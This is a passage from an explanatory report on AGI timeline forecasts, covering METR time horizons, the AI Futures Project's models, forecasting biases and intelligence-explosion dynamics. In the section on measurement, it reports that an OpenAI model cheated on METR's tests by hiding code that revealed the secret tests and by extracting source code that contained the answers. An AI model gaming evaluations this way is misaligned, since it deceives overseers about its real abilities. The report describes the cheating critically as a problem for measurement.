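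Extrapolating the 80 percent horizon gives much later dates. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had an 80 percent horizon of 27 minutes, and getting from there to a working month takes 8.5 doublings. The horizon would reach a month in September 2028 if it doubles every four months, and in late 2030 if it doubles every seven. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) judged it unlikely that AI would do month-long tasks with 80 percent reliability by the start of 2028, which is consistent with both trends.

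METR is also running out of difficult tasks. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the enlarged task set as nearly saturated. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, only five of the 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, so METR could say only that Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model, had a horizon of at least 16 hours. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration in early 2026 may be real or a statistical artefact.

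Cheating makes the measurement even less reliable. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed the secret tests. In another, the model extracted source code that contained the expected answer. The Decoder reports that the model's horizon is 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treats these attempts. METR considers neither figure reliable. They differ by 4.6 doublings, or about a year and a half of progress at the faster rate.

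Witkin's more basic complaint is that METR timed a very small and unrepresentative group of people. If these testers were twice as slow as typical professionals on every task, all the horizons would be twice as long as they should be. The doubling time would not change, and the dates above would be only one doubling time later. But if the testers were especially slow on long tasks, of which METR has the fewest, the trend itself would be too steep.

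### Does the trend carry over to real work?

METR has acknowledged that its tasks are tidier than most jobs. Witkin lists several differences that METR described: a program can score every task, no task involves other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and few carry a severe penalty for a mistake. Lee adds that people at work often have to find out what needs doing, and may disagree afterwards about whether somebody did it well.

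In November 2026, METR tried to address this with longer, more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that exponential improvement continued on some tasks, but that models did worse on tasks that required judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

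These results fit how companies train their models. Companies rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. This works best when a computer can check the answer, and is much harder to apply to tasks like choosing a research direction, where success may take months to show.

Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks in real work than METR's chart suggests. He also finds that the gap is growing. Between June and October 2026, the length of real tasks that AI completed at OpenAI with 80 percent success grew far more slowly than METR's extrapolated trend.

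This is the best evidence against reading METR's horizon as a measure of ordinary work, because it comes from work that people needed done. But four months is a short period for estimating a growth rate, and Naam has little data from Anthropic. People also hand different tasks to AI as it improves, so a slow rise in the length of completed tasks could partly reflect what they choose to delegate. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026), a benchmark of valuable professional work, gives some support to his view of current ability. The top score was 12 percent across fields such as chip design, biology and law. But Kan and colleagues set out to build a hard test, and a low score on a new benchmark is little evidence of how long scores will stay low.

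### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) uses measurements like METR's as inputs to a model of AI research. Its main quantity is effective compute, the computing power used to train an AI system multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. More chips and better research both raise it. As AI systems improve, they contribute more to research, so effective compute grows faster.

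The model has three stages. AI first automates coding. It then acquires research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments are worth running, which at present keeps human researchers necessary. The last stage is an intelligence explosion. The forecasters attach a milestone to each step:

- An Automated Coder is good enough that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
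- A superhuman AI researcher meets a similar standard for the whole of AI research.
- A top-expert-dominating AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.
- A superintelligence is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

Each forecaster enters a range of values for every uncertain quantity, and many runs with different values produce a probability distribution of arrival dates. In August 2026 the team added the assumption that developers must train a new model before they benefit from better algorithms. This made very fast intelligence explosions less likely.

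At first the forecasters used METR's time horizon to estimate the effective compute needed for an Automated Coder. They had to decide how long a horizon such a system would have. Kokotajlo originally said three years at 80 percent success, then reduced it to one year in April because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If the horizon doubles every four months, that change alone brings the milestone forward by more than six months. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) acknowledges that it is unclear whether any finite horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder.

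They therefore added two other methods, one that extrapolates AI companies' revenue and one that extrapolates coding uplift, the number of times faster engineers work with AI. The uplift method, which they prefer, is simple enough to do by hand. It assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially, because an uplift of one means no help at all. Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. The number of doublings is

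log₂((20 − 1)/(2 − 1)) = log₂(19) = 4.2,

which takes 21 months and gives May 2028.

The current uplift is uncertain. Anthropic's employees reported an average of 4 in a survey, while a METR study found between 1.04 and 1.2. The study probably underestimated the uplift, because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Starting from 4 gives September 2027, and starting from 1.2 gives May 2029. If the five-month doubling time is right, this large disagreement about the current uplift shifts the forecast by only 20 months.

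The medians for an Automated Coder moved steadily earlier during the year:

| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Brendan Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | – |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | – |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |

The ranges around these medians are wide. In August, Lifland gave a 10 percent chance that an Automated Coder would arrive by June 2027 and a 10 percent chance that it would arrive after October 2070. Halstead's corresponding dates were January 2027 and January 2050. All these forecasts assume that companies go as fast as they technically can.

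### The November update

In November the team moved its forecast for the superhuman AI researcher, a more demanding milestone, to 2027. It did so mainly because METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before and that AI had caused most of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had put the chance of such a large speedup by November below 4 percent.

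They then tried several ways of turning the new estimate into a date. Keeping only the model's runs that matched a 1.7-fold speedup gave a median of February 2027 for the superhuman AI researcher. A straight-line projection of research taste gave July or September 2027, depending on how they handled uncertainty. Projecting the share of research Anthropic has automated gave late 2027, and projecting employees' reported productivity gains gave mid-2028.

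These methods agree fairly well, but they aren't independent. Most rely on METR's report or on figures from Anthropic, so an error in either would affect several of them. The team says it published quickly because of the urgency and that the modelling may contain errors, though it doubts any would change the main conclusion. It describes its attempt to explain why the August forecast failed as highly preliminary.

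Outsiders cannot check much of this. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic redacted most of METR's reasoning about AI's share of the speedup, including the majority of the evidence METR found most convincing. METR's judgement deserves weight because it had eleven weeks of access to internal data, but a forecast that moved by years because of one partly secret report about one company could easily move back. Zvi Mowshowitz is less confident than the team about 2027, but he agrees that forecasts should move earlier. Without a slowdown, he would be surprised if nothing close to a superhuman AI researcher existed by the end of 2028. He also warns that small differences in how fast progress accelerates can change the date dramatically.

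The team expects little time between the superhuman AI researcher and much broader abilities. It gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028. If the superhuman AI researcher arrives in mid-2027, the remaining progress would take about six months or less in roughly half of the cases. A simple model by Tom Davidson, which the team also used, reaches superintelligence in around a year if software improvements alone can sustain an intelligence explosion. The team's December 2025 model forecast slower progress overall. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, relaying the Guardian, reports that it put autonomous coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence in 2034.

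### Grading *AI 2027*

The team became famous for an earlier scenario, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues' *AI 2027* (2025), which describes month by month how AI might automate its own development and reach superintelligence. Many readers took the title as a firm prediction. The authors later added a note saying that 2027 had been the single year they thought most likely, and that their median estimates were somewhat later.

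A detailed scenario is easier to grade than a median forecast because it includes predictions that can be checked along the way. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* compared the scenario with what had happened, and by April 2026 the team estimated that progress was running at roughly 65 percent of the predicted pace. At that pace, an event that the scenario places 12 months after publication happens after about 18. The team raised its estimate to between 70 and 90 percent in August. In November it concluded that, if METR was right, AI's contribution to the speed of research was five months ahead of the scenario.

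Progress varied widely across the measures behind the single percentage. One objection in an exchange on Second Thoughts is that the 65 percent figure mostly reflected benchmark scores and data centre construction, while the actual speedup from AI was only 17 percent of what the team had predicted. Revenue was at 80 percent of the predicted level, and a reply from the AI Futures side points out that it later exceeded the prediction.

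The estimated speedup from AI therefore went from the scenario's worst result to ahead of schedule within a year. Either AI became much more useful to researchers in 2026, or at least one of the two estimates is badly wrong. The team's changing forecasts make it hard to tell which explanation is right. Its December 2025 model put full coding automation three to five years later than its previous model had, largely because the team now expected smaller speedups before that point. If METR's estimate holds up, that revision was a mistake.

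### Biological anchors

The best-known earlier model underestimated the pace of progress. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation it would take to train a machine with abilities similar to a human's. She based the estimate on "biological anchors", such as the computation the brain performs and the computation in a human lifetime of learning. She then projected when a developer could afford that much computation, given cheaper hardware, better algorithms and larger budgets. Her median date for AI that would transform the economy was around 2050.

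A comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes a retrospective by the writer Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*. He finds that Cotra was close on how much companies would spend and how much computation a dollar would buy, and so more or less predicted the data centre boom. He says her large error was expecting algorithms to become only about 30 percent more efficient each year, an estimate based mainly on one paper about an image-recognition task. He puts the true figure at 200 percent.

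Over six years, growth of 30 percent a year multiplies efficiency by about 5, and growth of 200 percent a year multiplies it by about 730. A developer in 2026 could therefore do about 150 times more with the same hardware than Cotra's estimate implies. Forecasters now rarely begin with the brain, because they can directly measure what AI systems do. But her model remains a useful warning that one badly estimated growth rate can make a forecast's date wrong, even if its central idea is sound.

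### Reasons to expect slower progress

Exponential growth in AI depends on inputs, such as money, that can't grow exponentially for long. Kokotajlo and colleagues noted in April that Anthropic's annualized revenue had been growing tenfold every year and had reached the range of $10 billion. Three more years at that rate would bring it to $10 trillion, close to a tenth of world economic output. Revenue growth therefore has to slow by about the end of the decade unless AI makes the economy much larger. Investors can pay for data centres ahead of revenue, but not indefinitely.

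Computing power and electricity have similar limits. A company can double the size of a small training run by using more of the chips it already has, but doubling a run that already fills its largest data centre requires new buildings, more chips and another large supply of power, each of which can take years.

The philosopher Toby Ord, who has written a series of essays on AI and compute, expects appreciable slowing from 2027. One reason to expect this is that companies have recently made rapid gains by moving computing power into reinforcement learning. The amount used for reinforcement learning could grow very quickly while it was a small part of the total, but once it is a large part, it can grow only as fast as the total.

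For example, if METR's time horizon doubled every four months until February 2027 and then only once a year, it would reach 96 hours by the time of the slowdown. The slowdown would delay a time horizon of one working month by about seven months, to the end of 2027, and one of a working year by three years, to mid-2031. Slower growth in inputs also helps explain why forecasts have such long tails. The AI Futures Project says that computing power and the number of human researchers grow more slowly the further ahead it looks, so if AI misses the early dates, the remaining probability spreads over many more years.

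Better algorithms could make up for scarce hardware. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused Anthropic's acceleration, and saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks ahead. This weakens the argument that progress must stop when data centres stop growing. Hardware still limits progress, though, because researchers also need computing power to test new algorithms.

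Yann LeCun, who helped develop modern neural networks, has a different objection. He thinks language models are the wrong kind of system for human-level intelligence, because learning to predict text does not give a machine a good enough understanding of the physical world or the ability to plan in it. In his view, more computing power would not fix this. METR's results on judgement give him limited support. They show models struggling where answers are hard to check, but they don't show that better training would fail.

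LeCun's objection is much stronger against HLMI than against the AI Futures Project's first milestones. Writing code and running experiments on other AI systems require little knowledge of the physical world, so language models might automate AI research even if he is right about their limits. Reaching HLMI soon would then depend on whether automated researchers could invent the kind of system he thinks is necessary. If they couldn't, METR's time horizon might reach a working year on schedule while machines that can do every human task remained decades away.

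## Do forecasters place the event within their own lifetimes?

Many people who forecast a singularity also hope to benefit from it, so critics have long suspected them of choosing dates they will live to see. If the critics are right, a forecast of 2045 may depend more on the forecaster's age than on progress in machine intelligence, which would make it a poor guide for anyone else.

### The Maes-Garreau law

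In 1993 Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, gave a talk called "Why Immortality Is a Dead Idea". Some of her colleagues expected to escape death by copying their minds into computers. Maes found as many people as she could who had publicly predicted this, and compared the date each one gave with the year they would turn seventy. The roboticist Rodney Brooks later wrote that the years matched for all of them.

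Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired* magazine, turned this into a general law in *The Maes-Garreau Point* (2007). He named it after Maes and Joel Garreau, a journalist who had noticed the same hope about other technologies. The Maes-Garreau point is the latest date at which a prediction can come true while the person who made it is still alive. Kelly's law is that "most favorable predictions about future technology will fall within the Maes-Garreau Point."

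Kelly's law is weaker than the pattern Maes described. She found predicted dates just before the end of a normal lifespan, while any date before the predictor dies satisfies Kelly's law. A 30-year-old who expects the singularity in five years fits Kelly's law but not Maes's pattern.

Neither Maes nor Kelly had much evidence. Maes didn't keep her data. Kelly and a researcher gathered all the singularity predictions they could find and looked up the predictors' birth dates. Assuming everyone lives to 100, half of the predictions fell within the predictor's lifetime. That is short of "most", and a realistic lifespan would lower the share. Kelly also suggested a cause other than the fear of death, which is that people struggle to imagine the world after they are gone, so they tend to picture futures they would live to see.

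The best-known forecasts seem to fit Maes's pattern fairly well. The table includes one by Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, who wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

| Forecaster | Age when forecasting | Forecast | Age at the forecast date |
|---|---|---|---|
| I. J. Good | 48 | Ultraintelligent machine by 2000 | 84 |
| Herbert Simon | 49 | Machines can do any human work by 1985 | 69 |
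| Vernor Vinge | 48 | Greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030 | 61 to 86 |
| Ray Kurzweil | 57 | Human-level machines in 2029, singularity in 2045 | 81 and 97 |

Forecasters might also place the event within their own lifetimes without hoping that it will save them. People are often middle-aged when someone records their predictions, and they often predict that big changes are a few decades away. A 50-year-old who predicts a change in 30 years, for example, expects it at age 80. Distinguishing between these explanations requires a larger sample that includes people of different ages.

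### Tests of the law

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a database of 257 predictions made since 1950, 95 of which gave some kind of date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year. He used the midpoint if the predictor gave a range, and the year by which they thought human-level AI was 50 percent likely if they gave one. If they dated only superintelligence or a partial form of AI, he used that date unchanged.

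They could estimate the predictor's lifespan for 55 of the predictions. Of these, 12 (22 percent) put human-level AI within five years before or after the predictor's expected death. If the dates had been spread evenly over the thirty years before and after expected death, about 17 percent would have fallen in that window, so there is little sign of the clustering that Maes described.

Kaj Sotala also ran a rougher check that bears on Kelly's law. He assumed that everyone lives to 80 and counted how many predicted dates fell before the predictor's death. He found 31 out of 65, or 19 out of 46 counting only each person's earliest prediction. Both are below half, but his method was biased against the law. When he didn't know a predictor's age, he could include a prediction only if its date was so late that the person would obviously be dead by then. The true share could therefore be somewhat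 above half.

AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* uses a later version of the same database and reports a correlation of -0.017 between a predictor's age and the predicted wait for human-level AI. Kelly's law should produce a negative correlation, since older people have less time left. If everyone expected AI in the year they turned 80, for example, a 30-year-old would predict a wait of 50 years, a 70-year-old would predict 10, and the correlation would be -1. In the actual data, age accounts for only about 0.03 percent of the variation in predicted waits. AI Impacts acknowledges that some other effect could be masking the law.

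It also points out that human-level AI would not directly save anyone from death, whereas mind uploading or a singularity might. Wishful thinking could therefore affect forecasts of uploading, the kind Maes studied, without affecting forecasts of human-level machines. The tests are reassuring about surveys of AI researchers, but much less so about predictions that machines will soon cure ageing.

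### The error in the 2012 paper

The 2012 paper's more famous finding, that experts and non-experts made indistinguishable predictions, was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data did not identify anyone as an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column headed "expert authority", which recorded how a prediction had been reached. It seems to have covered both experts who gave no reasons beyond their own intuition and non-experts who relied on what experts thought. Some people, including Good and Kurzweil, appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the error.

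The error undermines the comparison between experts and non-experts. It doesn't affect the lifespan test, which used only ages and dates, or the paper's finding that 34 of the 95 predictions put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away. One popular explanation for this finding is that a date about twenty years off is close enough to make a researcher's work seem important, but too far off for anyone to prove the prediction wrong during the researcher's career. Choosing such dates would produce many predictions that fit Kelly's law even if the forecasters had no hope of immortality, because most 45-year-olds can expect to be alive at 65.

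### Why near dates cannot test Kelly's law

Suppose the evidence points to 2046 and all forecasters expect to die at 80. Some forecasters report that date. Others hope to see the event, and give an earlier date if they would otherwise miss it.

| Age in 2026 | Turns 80 in | Reports the evidence | Hopeful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2076 | 2046 | 2046 |
| 50 | 2056 | 2046 | 2046 |
| 70 | 2036 | 2046 | 2035 |

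The two kinds of forecaster differ only at age 70. In a sample of people aged 30 to 50, every prediction would fit Kelly's law even if nobody were hopeful. Current forecasts have the same problem. In the latest survey, AI researchers gave even odds of HLMI by 2042, which fits Kelly's law for anyone born after 1962.

Very early dates are some evidence against this kind of wishful thinking. A 35-year-old who wants to be saved from death can expect to be alive in both 2027 and 2047, so they have no personal need to choose 2027. They might still want it sooner for the sake of elderly parents. If forecasts for the late 2020s are biased, the cause is probably something else.

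### Other biases

People who think human-level AI is near are more likely to work on it and to publish predictions about it. After Grace found the error, Armstrong sorted the predictions by who had made them. Among researchers who worked specifically on AGI, 54 percent of predictions put human-level AI 10 to 25 years away. The figure was 47 percent for futurists, 27 percent for other AI researchers and 13 percent for everyone else. Half of that last group's predictions were for more than 75 years away, compared with 8 percent of AGI researchers' predictions. Armstrong warned that the data were very sparse, but the pattern is what one would expect if belief in early AGI leads people into the field. It could also mean that AGI researchers know something the others don't.

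Company heads have a more obvious motive, the need to attract investment. A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* asks why anyone listens to them about AGI when nobody trusts tobacco executives on the safety of tobacco. But even when we know the direction of a bias, we have to check past predictions to find its size.

Wishful thinking is also a poor explanation for forecasters who dread the outcome. In November, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #195* that superintelligent AI researchers, or even AIs capable of overthrowing governments, might arrive within a year if trends continue and nobody slows down. He meant this as a warning, and he recommended an interview in which the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave a similar one. Kelly's law doesn't cover such forecasts, because it applies only to favourable ones. But fear can also bias forecasts, since a warning attracts more attention if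 the danger is close.

AI Impacts suggests a better test, checking whether people who expect AI to be good for society also expect it sooner. If hope drives the predictions, optimists should give earlier dates than pessimists of the same age. Unlike the lifespan test, this one would also work for young forecasters.

Some pressures push dates later. A forecaster can look foolish if an early date proves wrong, but may never have to answer for a late one. A commenter on *Mis-estimating one parameter can ruin the whole project* used to think that forecasters chose early dates because they wanted to live to see AGI. The commenter now thinks that social pressure biased Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors report and others like it toward later dates, but admits that this is very hard to test.

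### Forecasts that were too early

Some early AI forecasts were badly wrong. Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any human work by 1985, but they could not. He also predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but a computer first beat the reigning champion in a match forty years later.

The founders of the field were similarly optimistic. In their proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, they expected a carefully chosen group to make significant progress on machine intelligence in one summer. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) calls the proposal wildly inaccurate, but argues that it would have seemed the most reliable estimate available at the time. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an outsider who criticised the field, was far more accurate, so a reader who went by credentials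 alone would have trusted the wrong side.

Kurzweil's record is mixed. In 1999 he predicted that by 2009 people would create most text by speaking to computers, which was much too early. Armstrong and colleagues had volunteers grade the predictions in his book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and the results were surprisingly good. But Kurzweil's assessment of his own predictions was very inaccurate, which Armstrong and colleagues considered a reason to doubt his later predictions. His date of 2029 for human-level machines looks far less eccentric now than in 2005, because it is only about three years before the Metaculus median for a general AI system.

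Vinge predicted in 1993 that a machine with greater-than-human intelligence would appear between 2005 and 2030. His forecast could still prove correct, but he died in 2024, so the event would come after his lifetime.

More recent predictions have failed too. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the unsigned website AI Forecast Ledger, has settled five predictions and marks four of them as missed. The misses include claims that AI would make radiologists obsolete, that it would write 90 percent of code by 2025, and that it would be smarter than any human by the end of that year. The site deliberately collects the loudest predictions, so its failure rate is weak evidence about forecasters in general. Developers of self-driving cars were also far too optimistic between 2017 and 2022, and several companies tried and failed to automate factory work.

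### Forecasts that were too late

Systematic forecasts of AI benchmarks have mostly erred in the other direction. In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 experts and superforecasters about threats to humanity and related technologies. Of the tournament's 172 questions, 38 now have known outcomes, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts with those outcomes. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened in AI.

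| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI, and the superforecasters did so by more. But both were too optimistic about two other technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost between $3.50 and $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture 32 times the actual amount, and experts expected 60 times.

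The next round of forecasts had a similar problem. In late 2025, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected the best AI system to solve 14 percent of the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, in 2026, and 33 percent by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed. That score is for one quarter's set of problems, and later sets may be harder. GPT-5.2 also solved only five problems out of fifteen, as a commenter on the post notes, and earlier models had between them already solved three.

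In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared several groups' forecasts with AI progress over the previous eighteen months. In March 2025, Todd had argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and some readers accused him of believing company hype. He now thinks he was too cautious. In August 2025, he forecast that AI would solve 32 percent of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97 percent in 2030. AI had solved 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026.

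Other groups made similar mistakes about different measures:

- Most forecasters expected METR's 80 percent time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it did so in April.
- Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had reached $100 billion by July.

Todd's forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies may turn out too high. For three of his five formal forecasts, the outcome fell within the range he had given. The other two forecasts were far too slow.

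He found that the heads of AI companies were among the few who had been too optimistic, and only slightly. He thought a reader who took their six-month predictions to mean six to eighteen months would have done quite well. This correction is useful for predictions about the next year, but it is much less clear that it works for "AGI in two to three years", because that prediction might be wrong about what AGI requires as well as about the pace.

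Todd gives two explanations for his mistakes. First, AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he didn't know whether the faster trend would last, so his forecasts often fell between the old trend and the new one. Second, he misread small gains on benchmarks. On the kind of curve he describes, moving from 2 to 4 percent is as big a step as moving from 10 to 20, because both are doublings. A forecaster who adds two points each time will predict progress that is far too slow.

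The largest surprise was in mathematics. In December 2024, the median AI researcher in the AI Impacts survey expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize. The median expert on Murphy and colleagues' panel gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040. OpenAI claimed a solution to one of them in September 2026, though Todd notes that formal validation could take years. In November, Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* that Anthropic's Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved another, the Riemann hypothesis. Their proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. If either result holds up, the survey's median was about 28 years too late.

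Forecasters have not always underestimated AI progress, however. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a median forecast of 40 percent on FrontierMath for the end of 2025, and the actual score was 40.7 percent. The median forecast was also about right on RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, but 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed the 32 specific milestones in the 2016 survey of AI researchers and concluded that the forecasts had been "just right" overall. Todd's headline claim that almost everyone underestimated progress is therefore too broad, though it fits most of the longer-range benchmark forecasts since 2022.

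### Do benchmark forecasts help to date human-level machines?

Todd expected AI to take four to five years to reach 97 percent on FrontierMath, but it came close in about thirteen months, roughly a quarter of the time. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts give a median of 2050 for AGI, assuming it comes this century. If they overestimated the wait by the same factor, the corrected median would be 2032.

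This correction isn't justified. Researchers design benchmarks to be just beyond the reach of current systems, and companies then work hard to improve their scores, so fast progress on them is normal. HLMI also includes physical work, where optimistic forecasts have repeatedly failed. And although a benchmark has a known target score, nobody knows what score on any existing test would correspond to human-level ability.

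Accuracy on short-range questions doesn't show whose long-range forecasts to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their views on the risks humanity faces by 2100. Those views concern risks rather than dates for AGI, but both involve the difficulty of judging something unprecedented. Individual participants also failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. The median of their forecasts was considerably more accurate, but there was no evidence that it beat the rule. The rule did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or quantities that change slowly.

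The economic forecasts are another reason for caution. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, even though AI improved faster than most of them expected. Someone who had known AI's scores in advance might have guessed that the economy would have changed more by now.

Daniel Kokotajlo's record shows the same weakness. Before *AI 2027*, he wrote the scenario *What 2026 Looks Like*. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds that the scenario's technical predictions mostly held up, including chatbots that reason by writing notes to themselves and then develop into agents, but its political and cultural predictions mostly did not. Nardo argues that politics, economics and culture now increasingly determine the course of AI. A good record on capabilities therefore supports forecasts of what AI will be able to do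 in the next year or two, but gives little support to forecasts of when people will benefit.

The track record counts against treating early dates as mere wishful thinking. Wishful thinking should have made recent forecasts too early, but most of the systematic ones were too late. The Forecasting Research Institute will run a more direct test in 2030, when it checks whether Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists. In 2022, domain experts put the chance that he will at 9 percent, and superforecasters put it at 1 percent.

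## From human-level machines to an intelligence explosion

How soon life would change after human-level machines arrive depends partly on whether they set off an intelligence explosion and how long it takes. Muehlhauser and Salamon thought there was "a good chance" that vastly superhuman AI would follow human-level AI through such an explosion, and they did not assume that computer chips would keep improving at their historical rate.

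The argument for an explosion has four premises:

1. Machines can do AI research.
2. More research effort produces better AI.
3. Better AI adds to research effort faster than new ideas get harder to find.
4. Nothing else that AI research needs, such as computing power, runs short.

Hardly anyone disputes that more research effort produces better AI, but people disagree strongly about the rest.

HLMI satisfies the first premise by definition. But machines might take over AI research years before they can do everything else, because it doesn't require skills such as surgery or plumbing. In that case the intelligence explosion would come first, and HLMI would be one of its results.

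### A model of the feedback loop

Let A be the quality of AI software, measured so that doubling A lets a company run twice as many equally good automated researchers on the same chips. Two effects then pull in opposite directions. Doubling the number of researchers multiplies the pace of progress by 2^λ, where λ is usually below 1 because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. Doubling A also uses up the easier ideas, which divides the pace by 2^β. Together they give

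growth rate of A = k × A^(λ − β),

where k sets the pace at the start. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* describes the same contest in words, with diminishing returns as the drag and self-improvement as the push.

If λ is larger than β, growth speeds up as the software improves. Each doubling of A takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. With β = 0.5, each doubling takes about 7 percent less time than the last if λ is 0.6, and about 7 percent more if λ is 0.4. The table gives the total time as a multiple of the first doubling's length.

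| Improvement in software | λ = 0.6 | λ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 doublings (about a thousandfold) | 7.5 | 13.9 |
| 20 doublings (about a millionfold) | 11.2 | 41.8 |
| Infinitely many doublings | 14.9 | Never finishes |

If the first doubling takes six months, the λ = 0.6 column reaches infinity in about seven and a half years. Software can't become infinitely good, so some physical limit would have to stop the process before then. With λ = 0.4, progress never stops, but the millionfold improvement takes 21 years, compared with less than six for λ = 0.6.

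The exponents determine whether progress keeps accelerating, but not how fast it is at the start. Suppose software used to double in quality every six months, and full automation suddenly makes progress ten times faster. The first doubling then takes 18 days. Even with λ = 0.4, ten doublings take only about eight months, compared with five years at the old pace. A loop too weak to sustain itself could therefore still produce a burst of rapid progress. A loop that does sustain itself could also be slow. With λ = 0.6 and a first doubling that takes two years, ten doublings take about fifteen years, which few people would call an explosion.

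### Can machines do AI research?

AI already does a growing share of the work at AI companies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how staff at first wrote everything themselves, then copied snippets of code from chatbots, and from 2025 used agents that could write and edit entire files.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026, estimated that the share of the company's AI research and development that its model Claude "leads" was 26 percent in August, up from under 1 percent in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic was assessing itself, using ratings from models it sells. If the 26 percent is a share of the hours staff used to spend, handing all of that work to Claude would let the same staff do only about 1.35 times as much (1/0.74). Any larger gain would have to come from Claude's help with the other 74 percent.

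OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete research tasks without help. Between March and October, the success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks that would take four to eight. Fitting METR's curve to these figures, with three and six hours as the typical task lengths, gives a 50 percent time horizon of roughly 54 minutes in March and 2 hours 20 minutes in October, or one doubling every five months.

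These numbers partly support Naam's claim that METR's chart overstates what AI does in real work, since a horizon of two or three hours is far below Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours. But the growth rate is close to METR's. Naam found much slower growth at 80 percent success from June onwards, so the estimated growth rate depends heavily on the success rate and the starting month.

Success also varies with the type of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35 percent of those for launching them, and 25 percent of those for writing code for the systems that run finished models. Researchers evidently value the help. When OpenAI asked what they would trade to keep their coding agents for three months, the median answers to two separate questions were 30 percent of their team's computing power and 40 percent of its staff.

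*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. If the robot can reach only the low branches, its owner gets a burst of apples and then goes back to picking the high ones by hand. A large early gain from AI would likewise be poor evidence of later progress, because it may come from easy improvements that nobody had bothered to make.

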